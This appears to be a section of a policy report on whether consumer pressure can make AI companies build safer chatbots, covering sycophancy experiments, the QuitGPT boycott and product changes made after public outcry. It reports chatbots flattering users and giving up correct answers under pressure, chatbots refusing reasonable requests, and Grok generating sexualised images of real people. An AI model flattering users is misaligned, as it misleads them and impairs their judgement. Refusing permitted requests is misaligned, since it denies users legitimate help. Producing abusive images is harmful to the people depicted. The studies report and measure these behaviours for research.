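The plans were imaginary, so nobody paid these amounts, and only 18% of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The estimates also leave out every choice in which people rejected both plans. Zou treats the figures as a guide to how much people value one feature compared with another, not as market prices. Zou works for Profound, a company in the AI business, so it would be useful for researchers without a commercial interest to repeat the experiment.

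How much people value privacy depends heavily on how they are asked. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Americans were unwilling to let a chatbot see their email or search history in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. That seems to imply a much higher value than the few dollars in Zou's survey. The two studies asked about different data, but earlier research also found that people ask for a lot to reveal sensitive facts and will pay little to protect the same facts. A company that charges extra for privacy can collect only what people will pay for it.

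Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, ran an experiment with 610 people using real money. Participants could let an AI system personalise a shopping task. This earned them more, but their data might leak to a pricing algorithm that would offer them a worse deal. A comparison group faced a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same as in the comparison group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, they were less likely to use it than people who faced a surcharge with the same uncertain odds. A campaign that warned vaguely about chatbots might therefore put people off all of them, including any that added a safeguard.

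Later in the experiment, participants could bid for a label that revealed whether a new AI system would leak their data. On average, they bid more than the label could be expected to save them, which suggests people will pay for reliable information about a risk. But the researchers guaranteed that the label was accurate and had just shown participants what a leak would cost. Real labels, such as Apple's privacy labels for apps, sometimes misstate what a company does with data. Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers would not pay even a small premium for privacy.

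### Concern and knowledge

More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on them. Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their chat history or using a temporary chat. People who knew their assistant's training policy had taken, on average, 0.34 more steps than otherwise similar people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a 1-to-5 scale was associated with 0.17 more steps.

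Zou concludes that knowledge, not concern, determines whether people act. The evidence is less clear, because Zou compares the whole difference between knowing and not knowing with only a one-point difference in concern. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest would be associated with 0.67 more steps, about twice the increase associated with knowledge. But most users are already concerned, so a campaign has more room to increase knowledge. People may also learn about the training policy while changing their privacy settings, in which case their knowledge would be a result of acting rather than a cause.

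If knowledge leads to action, a campaign should teach facts about specific products, such as which assistants train on conversations and where to find the setting that controls this. This fits the research on prebunking, in which the effects of a repeated practical lesson lasted longer than those of a repeated warning.

### Putting a price on behaviour

What people will pay for privacy is a poor guide to what they will pay for safer model behaviour. A promise that nobody will read a conversation doesn't change a chatbot's answers, so the user gives up only money. A less flattering chatbot gives different answers, which some people will like less. Neither Zou nor Erlei and colleagues asked what people would pay for fewer invented facts or better handling of a crisis.

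*PRISM-X* (2026) uses a method that could test whether users will pay for safer AI. Participants talk to four assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random, and participants get the subscription at the cost of providing it, but only if their bid at least matches that cost. Since a higher bid does not raise the price, participants do best by bidding what the assistant is worth to them. If two of the assistants differed only in a safeguard, the difference between a participant's bids would measure how much they would pay for that safeguard.

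Some indirect evidence comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would pay for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for them). People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those who would pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. If a safeguard increases trust, it may bring a company more subscribers without letting it charge each of them more.

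The median amount people would pay also varied by task, at $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, the lowest of all the categories. Companies therefore have little revenue to gain from making their products safer for mental health conversations, even though failing to handle a crisis does the most harm there.

### Users often prefer flattery

With sycophancy, many people prefer the less safe product, so the problem goes beyond a low price. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants read about a dispute, imagined that they had behaved in a way that members of an online forum had judged wrong, and then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own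 lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that regulators should require companies to test for sycophancy before releasing a model.

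In this experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Few companies would sell such a harsh chatbot as the safer alternative. Participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot partly because they disliked constant criticism.

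In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk to three unlabeled chatbots and then choose one to continue with. One chatbot was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral and presented several points of view. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

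A longer experiment by the same researchers suggests that people don't tire of constant praise. For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked regularly about personal matters with one of the three chatbots or were in a group without a chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also became slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral chatbot did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users are unlikely to blame a chatbot for such a small change, so it probably won't make them switch.

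Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more flattery always wins more approval. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. One put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. A simulated user then repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

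The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others to use one for feedback on emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. These results suggest that a company could lose users' approval by making its chatbot more accurate, and probably would not gain any by making it more flattering.

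Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. How a chatbot disagrees may also matter. The milder sycophantic version could still point out mistakes if it did so gently, and people rated it about as highly as the default. A company might be able to reduce harmful agreement without losing customers if it kept the friendly tone.

Not everyone wants flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, 45% of people chose one of the other two chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, of which about 9.5% expressed serious concern and about 10% were positive. One user blamed the flattery for a mistaken belief that a project would succeed. Others valued the support. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich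 and Zannettou, 2026) notes that some ChatGPT users felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and protested.

There is probably a market for a franker chatbot, but a company that already serves the majority would risk losing some of its current customers to reach that market. None of these experiments measured what people did with their own money or subscriptions, so they are better evidence of what people prefer than of how many customers a company would lose by changing its chatbot.

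### Whether users can see the difference

Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, said in a Stanford article (2026) that users know models flatter them. But users seem much less able to notice flattery in a particular conversation. Participants in the experiments called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the non-sycophantic one. This is another reason for a campaign to compare named chatbots instead of warning that they all flatter.

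In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly recruited from online technology communities. Of 170 answers about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, 38 (22.4%) mentioned invented facts and only five (2.9%) mentioned sycophancy. Censorship was the next most common complaint after invented facts, with 26 answers (15.3%), a category that included refusals of reasonable requests. Some visible safety measures therefore annoy users, and a company whose chatbot refuses more requests may lose customers.

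These technology enthusiasts are better placed than most people to compare chatbots, and 82% of the users who gave full answers used at least two. They still rated the three leading products almost equally, with average satisfaction between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. If the three products differed in safety, the satisfaction ratings did not reflect it.

Trust is not closely tied to choice either. Zou asked users to rank AI companies by trustworthiness. Among those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Google's Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

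Claude was much more popular for some tasks. It was the main assistant for 33% of coding, which suggests that people choose it because it is useful for their work. Rahimzadeh and colleagues likewise link its improving reputation on Reddit to its coding tool. A reputation for safety may help a company when users are choosing between products that do the job equally well, but reputation alone has not made Claude the most popular assistant.

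Independent ratings could help users who cannot judge safety for themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Common Sense Media, which advises parents, rates individual AI products for children. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer.

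These ratings measure different things, and a user could easily misread them. A company might earn a good grade for its plans to prevent a catastrophe while its chatbot still flatters people. A product rating for children is closer to what a parent needs, although it can go out of date when the company changes the model. The Los Angeles hygiene grades reached diners because restaurants had to display them in the window, but an AI rating that people have to look up will mainly reach those already worried enough to search for it.

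### Consumers and business customers

A campaign aimed at the public has the most influence over companies that earn their money from the public. In Zou's survey, users reported whether they, their employer or their school paid for their plan, which allows a rough comparison.

| Product | Users who pay themselves | Users whose employer or school pays | Share of paying users who pay themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
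| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% | 79% |
| Claude | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% | 66% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 8% | 20% | 28% |

Of the four, ChatGPT appears to depend most on individual customers and Copilot least. Someone who dislikes Copilot at work usually cannot cancel it, so a campaign would have to persuade the employer's purchasing department. The figures count people, not revenue, and exclude companies that pay to build an AI model into their own software.

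Business sales probably matter more to Anthropic than these figures suggest. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical managers in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models how AI companies could use their models to disadvantage rivals. It finds that Anthropic's power to do so is mainly in coding tools for businesses, with little in consumer products.

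Business customers could still push AI companies towards some safeguards. An employer can test several models before signing a contract, and it bears the consequences when a model invents a legal case or a financial figure. It has much less reason to pay for a model that responds better to a teenager in crisis, because its staff use the model for work. Protection for children and vulnerable users therefore depends more on regulators or on consumers, who often cannot see the problem.

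### How many customers would have to leave

An invented example shows how large a loss of customers would have to be. Suppose that an AI company has 50 million subscribers, earns $120 a year in profit from each, and could add a safeguard for $300 million. Profit per subscriber is $10 a month. Leaving legal costs aside, the formula for when a safeguard pays gives the share of subscribers it must keep to break even:

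**share of subscribers = $300 million ÷ (50 million × $10 × months away) = 60% ÷ months away**

| Time customers would stay away | Share needed to break even | Number of subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 30 million |
| 3 months | 20% | 10 million |
| 6 months | 10% | 5 million |
| 12 months | 5% | 2.5 million |

The safeguard pays for itself if it stops more than 5% of subscribers from leaving for a year, or more than 20% from leaving for three months.

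Even a campaign that persuades millions of users could fail to give the company a financial reason to add the safeguard. Suppose it reaches 30 million of the company's subscribers and convinces half of them that their chatbot lacks the safeguard. If one in five of those 15 million cancels, the company loses 3 million customers, or 6% of its subscribers. But if half of those customers come back after a month and the rest stay away for a year, the company loses only $195 million in profit, so it would save money by leaving the product as it is.

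A loss of 5% is possible. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT how they would respond to a 25% price rise. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. However, people do not always do what they say in surveys. Subscribers would see a price rise on every bill, while a missing safeguard may never affect them. People who use several assistants could also move their sensitive questions to a safer one and keep paying for the other.

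Users' preference for flattery raises the threshold further. If a less sycophantic model caused another 2% of subscribers to leave for a year, the company would lose $120 million on top of the $300 million cost. To break even, the safeguard would then have to keep 7% of subscribers for a year. A safeguard that users do not notice, or one that parents want, would avoid this extra loss.

Legal risk can lower the threshold much more than a slightly better advertisement could. If the safeguard cut the chance of $1.5 billion in penalties by ten percentage points, it would save the company an expected $150 million. To pay for itself, it would then have to keep only 2.5% of subscribers from leaving for a year, down from 5%. If the expected legal saving were $300 million, the safeguard would pay for itself even if it kept no one from leaving.

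## What public pressure on AI companies has changed so far

Since 2025, AI companies have changed their products several times after public criticism. Lawsuits or regulators played a part in each change that protects children. The largest organised boycott, QuitGPT, got OpenAI to change the wording of a military contract within days, but this did not alter how ChatGPT behaves with users.

### How QuitGPT grew

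The QuitGPT campaign began in early February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that a loose coalition of activists started it when public records revealed the Brockman donation. They also objected to US immigration authorities' use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers told Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information, that their first Instagram post drew 20 million views.

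QuitGPT's own count of its supporters rose quickly. Futurism reported a claim of 700,000 in February. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* gave the count as 1.5 million just after the military contract, and Everything-PR gave it as 2.5 million around a protest on 3 March. By June the campaign claimed four million on its website.

These numbers do not measure how many people left ChatGPT. The 1.5 million included people who had only shared a message on social media. According to Tom's Guide, the campaign based the four million on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data," which could count the same person several times. Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, put sign-ups at just over 17,000 when the website claimed 700,000 commitments. Psst.org nevertheless introduces its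 interview by saying that four million people were moved to cancel their subscriptions.

The organisers' estimate of cancellations is far lower, at just over 200,000, and Psst.org says it has not verified that figure. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI about $48 million over a year. That is roughly 0.2% of the company's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $25 billion by the end of February. The estimate is also far below the millions of customers that the invented company in the break-even example had to lose before a safeguard paid for itself.

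### The Pentagon contract

On Friday 27 February, talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department broke down. Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes." It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing surveillance law. Critics pointed out that the department could lawfully buy location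 records and browsing histories from data brokers.

Users reacted at once. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% between Friday and Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) also reports that one-star reviews rose by 775% that Saturday. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached first place in Apple's US app store the same day, up from 124th a month earlier.

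These percentages do not measure how many people left. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and a user can keep using the service in a web browser. Lee puts ChatGPT's US daily users only 2% below the previous week's level, while its global daily users rose by 3% on Monday 2 March. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger than Claude's, so a large gain in users for Claude could make little difference to ChatGPT.

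The organisers told Psst.org that uninstalls rose by almost 600%, about twice the largest daily jump that Lee reports.

### What OpenAI conceded

Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, to rework the company's contract with the department. On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two new clauses. The main one, which begins "consistent with applicable laws," forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans at home. The other states that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with data it has bought.

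OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. In a message to staff, Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the change a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), which quotes Bullock, also reports other legal experts' doubts that OpenAI could enforce the restrictions. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's confusing statements that week raised further questions about how readily it would do what the government asked.

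Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." The government generally treats its surveillance of Americans under these authorities as incidental to another purpose. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentionally" surveilling any of them.

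He also questions the word "surveillance." The government has long maintained that it covers collecting data but not searching data an agency already holds. AI models make it easier to search large collections of data.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is open to a similar objection. If it means that any lawful surveillance is acceptable, the clause adds little, because existing law has permitted very broad programmes. For a decade, the government used one section of a foreign intelligence law to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. But a court might read the clause as a promise that goes beyond the law, since otherwise there was little reason to add it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place," which supports the sceptics because it suggests the department did not think it had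 given much up.

Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. Later that week, OpenAI was negotiating for further safeguards, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

Even if the clauses work, they only restrict what one customer may do with OpenAI's models. They do not make ChatGPT less flattering, stop it inventing facts, or change how it responds to a child or a user in crisis. The concession also did not address the boycott's original demand, that the executives stop making political donations. The organisers repeated that demand in the Psst.org interview, and by then they also wanted the company to refuse work on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

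### Who moved OpenAI

The timing suggests lost customers did not force the change. OpenAI announced the new clauses two days after the first jump in uninstalls, too early for anyone to know how many users would stay away. Sensor Tower's later figures put the peak in the week of 9 to 15 March, after the announcement.

OpenAI's own staff were a more immediate problem. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the department's terms because it "cared about placating employees." He had an interest as a competitor, wrote the memo before the new clauses existed, and later apologised for its tone, but his claim fits the other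 evidence.

News coverage also added to the pressure on OpenAI. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X, and Axios reported that the agreement seemed to be in danger unless OpenAI dealt with the fears about surveillance. QuitGPT helped publicise those fears, but so did Anthropic's public refusal, and it is hard to separate the pressure the organisers claim to have caused from the effect of the news itself. Brayden King's research on boycotts found that companies concede mainly when coverage is heavy, which is what happened here.

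The protest on 3 March drew only about three dozen people to OpenAI's headquarters. Most of those who spoke to Platformer used AI regularly, and their complaints included surveillance, electricity prices, billionaires and human extinction. No single chatbot safeguard could have satisfied them.

Institutional customers may be easier to count and harder to replace. The organisers say that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. That is more than OpenAI would earn from about 4,200 individual subscribers paying $20 a month. The organisers did not say that the university had agreed.

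### Whether users stayed away

The reaction lasted weeks, much longer than the pro-Goya buying surge, which faded within three weeks. The table gives Sensor Tower's uninstall estimates, as Lee, Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, and Futurism report them.

| Period in 2026 | ChatGPT uninstalls | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Up 295% | The day before |
| 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% | Average of the previous 30 days |
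| 9 to 15 March, the peak week | About 200% higher | The app's average |
| March | Up 413% | March 2025 |
| April | Up 132% | April 2025 |

By June, uninstalls had fallen back closer to their average, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*

The comparisons with 2025 exaggerate the anger because an app with more users has more uninstalls even without a protest. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Much of April's increase in uninstalls may therefore reflect the app's growth, but March's increase is too large for growth alone to explain.

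Claude had more daily US downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT has led every day since. But Huang reports that the gap stayed much narrower than before, and Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later. Some of the people who switched in protest probably stayed, but other users came for different reasons, since Claude was already growing quickly among professionals.

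Companies considering a refusal like Anthropic's would have to weigh a burst of consumer support against government retaliation. The refusal brought Anthropic publicity and customers, and subscription revenue from its app rose by 28% on 27 February and by another 25% the next day. But Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon formally declared it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

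ChatGPT's market share fell below half in March, though the boycott may not have caused this. Sensor Tower measures share by counting each assistant's unique users on mobile apps and the web. In May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%.

ChatGPT's share was already falling by about one percentage point a month before the QuitGPT boycott began, from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% in December 2025 (Digital Applied, 2026). At that pace it would have reached about 47.6% by May 2026. The actual figure was 1.2 points lower. The boycott may explain some of that difference, but so may the popularity of new rival products.

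*ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same trend using another company's data, which covers only apps. ChatGPT's share dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's grew from 14.7% to 25.2%. Google had released a stronger model and a popular image generator, and it can offer Gemini to everyone with an Android phone. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post recommending the boycott, cites ChatGPT's fall as evidence that OpenAI was vulnerable. OpenAI may have been vulnerable, but the campaign started after the fall and so cannot have caused it.

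Gemini's growth is also awkward for the boycotters, because Google had its own Defense Department contract. One protester told Platformer that the week's events had led her to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini.

ChatGPT can lose market share without losing users, because many people use two assistants and the whole market has grown. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users on mobile in May, according to Sensor Tower (2026). EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) describes a separate count of visits and app sessions. By that count, ChatGPT's use was flat from July 2025, seven months before the boycott, until June 2026, then grew to a record in September.

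In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI, arguing that none of the leading companies has a serious plan for the technology's risks (*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, 2026). Boycotting the whole industry avoids sending users to a competitor with the same faults. But, as with any warning against all chatbots, no company gains by improving first unless the boycott ends for companies that improve.

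### Changes to the products themselves

Public pressure has changed AI products in other cases, though none of them began with a planned awareness campaign. The table sets out six.

| Case | Trigger and who pressed | What changed | How fast | Did it last? | Lawsuits and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | An update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and users complained online | OpenAI withdrew the update | Within about a week | The update did not return, but OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's manner again from October | None |
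| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, and attached users protested | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users | Within days | Until February 2026 | None |
| ChatGPT parental controls, September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sued over his death, which newspapers covered widely | Parents could link to a teenager's account, limit its features and receive alerts | About five weeks | Controls stayed optional, and a teenager could unlink the account | The lawsuit, then a Federal Trade Commission inquiry |
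| Character.AI, November 2025 | Families sued over harm to children, including the death of Sewell Setzer | The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 months after the Setzer lawsuit | Depended on how well it could identify children | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill |
| Sexualised images from Grok, January 2026 | Users made such images of real women and children; victims and governments protested | X limited image tools to subscribers, then blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes | About three weeks | Only partly, since journalists could still obtain such images weeks later | Investigations in Britain and California; Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
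| Alerts to police, March 2026 | Canada's government objected that OpenAI had not warned police about the user behind a shooting | Altman promised stronger rules on notifying police | Within weeks | A promise at that stage | Direct government pressure |

### Two protests about flattery

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is the clearest example of users alone making a chatbot safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many people found the flattery so extreme that they could not use the model. This helped bring about the withdrawal, because a sudden, absurd change is easy to notice. People are much less likely to complain about the steady, moderate flattery that participants in experiments often mistake for objectivity.

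OpenAI explained afterwards that its trials with a sample of users had looked good before the release. It had also added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which probably weakened the model's resistance to flattering users. The company's ordinary measures of customer satisfaction had therefore favoured the worse product, and only public complaints revealed the problem.

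Four months later, users pressed in the opposite direction. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it presented as less sycophantic, and people who missed the old model protested under the slogan "#Keep4o." Altman soon announced that paying users could have GPT-4o back. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, but said this did not make it more sycophantic.

The protesters did not usually ask for flattery itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users complained that GPT-5 ignored their feelings or was less creative, and one compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" for removing the choice.

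A larger and later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified the reasons protesters gave. Of these, 48.3% concerned the model's style, its personalised support or trust in it, 33.4% concerned users' rights and the public good, and 17.3% concerned the lack of an equivalent replacement.

These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they do not represent ChatGPT's users in general. But companies hear from the same group. A campaign against sycophancy would have to compete with customers who are attached to the flattering model and can name the product they want back.

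In October 2025 Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o in the ways people had liked. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Users would choose whether they wanted a friendlier personality, which respects adults' preferences but does little for someone whose judgement the friendly chatbot is impairing.

Public anger led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, a less cautious model, to ChatGPT for six months. The company removed it again in February 2026 despite renewed protests, after saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

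### Protection for minors and limits on images

Changes that protect children took longer and depended much more on the law. In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company said it would soon introduce parental controls, and it released them at the end of September. It may have been working on them already, but the lawsuit and the coverage gave it a strong reason to finish. The controls only help families who know about them and whose children agree to link their accounts, so an awareness campaign could make this safeguard more useful.

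Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, made a more drastic change. After Setzer's mother sued in October 2024, the company added warnings and a separate model for younger users. A year later it announced a ban on open-ended conversations between under-18s and its characters, which took effect on 25 November 2025. By then it faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Giving up some of its users makes little sense as a way to win customers, but it is reasonable if the legal risk of keeping them is high enough.

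The Grok case most clearly separates the effect of political pressure from that of pressure on sales. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and people can use it on X. At the end of December 2025, users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. On 9 January, X limited the image tools to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse instead of ending it. Over the next five days, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. On 14 January, X announced that it would block all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

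Meanwhile, Grok's share of the app market rose to a new high of 15.2% that January, from 1.6% a year earlier, according to Nolan's figures. Musk's companies therefore had little commercial reason to act except the threat of fines and national bans.

In a Canadian case from March 2026, pressure also came through government. OpenAI had not told police about worrying activity by the person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian government said Altman agreed to strengthen the company's rules on notifying police. These rules affect how the company handles dangerous conversations more than what the chatbot says, and they can also discourage users from discussing violent thoughts they would never act on.

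Journalists, grieving families and victims deserve some of the credit in these cases, along with regulators. They made the harm visible, and without them the regulators might have acted later or not at all. But their publicity was far more specific than a general campaign about AI. They named a product, described what it had done, and made it obvious what the company could change.

### How AI companies answer

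AI companies have also spent heavily to attract customers and influence politics. US spending on advertising for generative AI more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huang. OpenAI's spending rose by over 800% from a year earlier and Anthropic's by 1,184%. Competition for users explains this better than fear of campaigners does, but campaigners would still have to compete with the advertising for public attention. Sensor Tower counted $1.3 billion of AI-themed digital advertising in the US between January and May 2026. That total includes advertisers outside the AI industry, but it is more than ten times what the truth campaign spent in its best-funded year.

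Companies also present themselves as safe. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, it claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Anthropic has made safety central to its reputation. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire.

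In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that such advertising backfires. Airlines learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertisements because it reminds people of crashes, and Gioino thinks Anthropic's warnings make the public afraid of all AI companies, including Anthropic. Gioino does not measure the advertisement's effect on viewers. Amodei instead blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits.

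The comparison with airlines is also imperfect. Airlines could stop talking about safety because regulators already held them all to strict standards. Carmakers, which can cite published crash ratings, do advertise safety. Anthropic's advertisement raised worries about AI but gave viewers no comparable way to check whether Claude was safer than ChatGPT.

Anthropic also released a tool for importing users' stored memories from other chatbots around the time of the boycott, according to Lee. Users who had stored months of personal details in ChatGPT could transfer them, which made it easier to join the boycott and also served Anthropic's commercial interests.

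Political spending poses a bigger obstacle to campaigns that depend on new laws. By early March 2026, pro-AI-industry political committees had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as pro-regulation committees, according to Platformer. Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on the midterm elections, more than it had ever spent on an election. Tobacco companies similarly used lobbyists to weaken state campaigns.

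Brockman's donation came before QuitGPT and provoked it, so not all of this money was a response to critics. The post recommending the boycott also objects to a political fund with more than $125 million that opposes politicians who want to regulate AI. This political spending gave campaigners one of their best arguments for leaving ChatGPT, and months into the boycott they were still asking OpenAI's executives to stop the spending.
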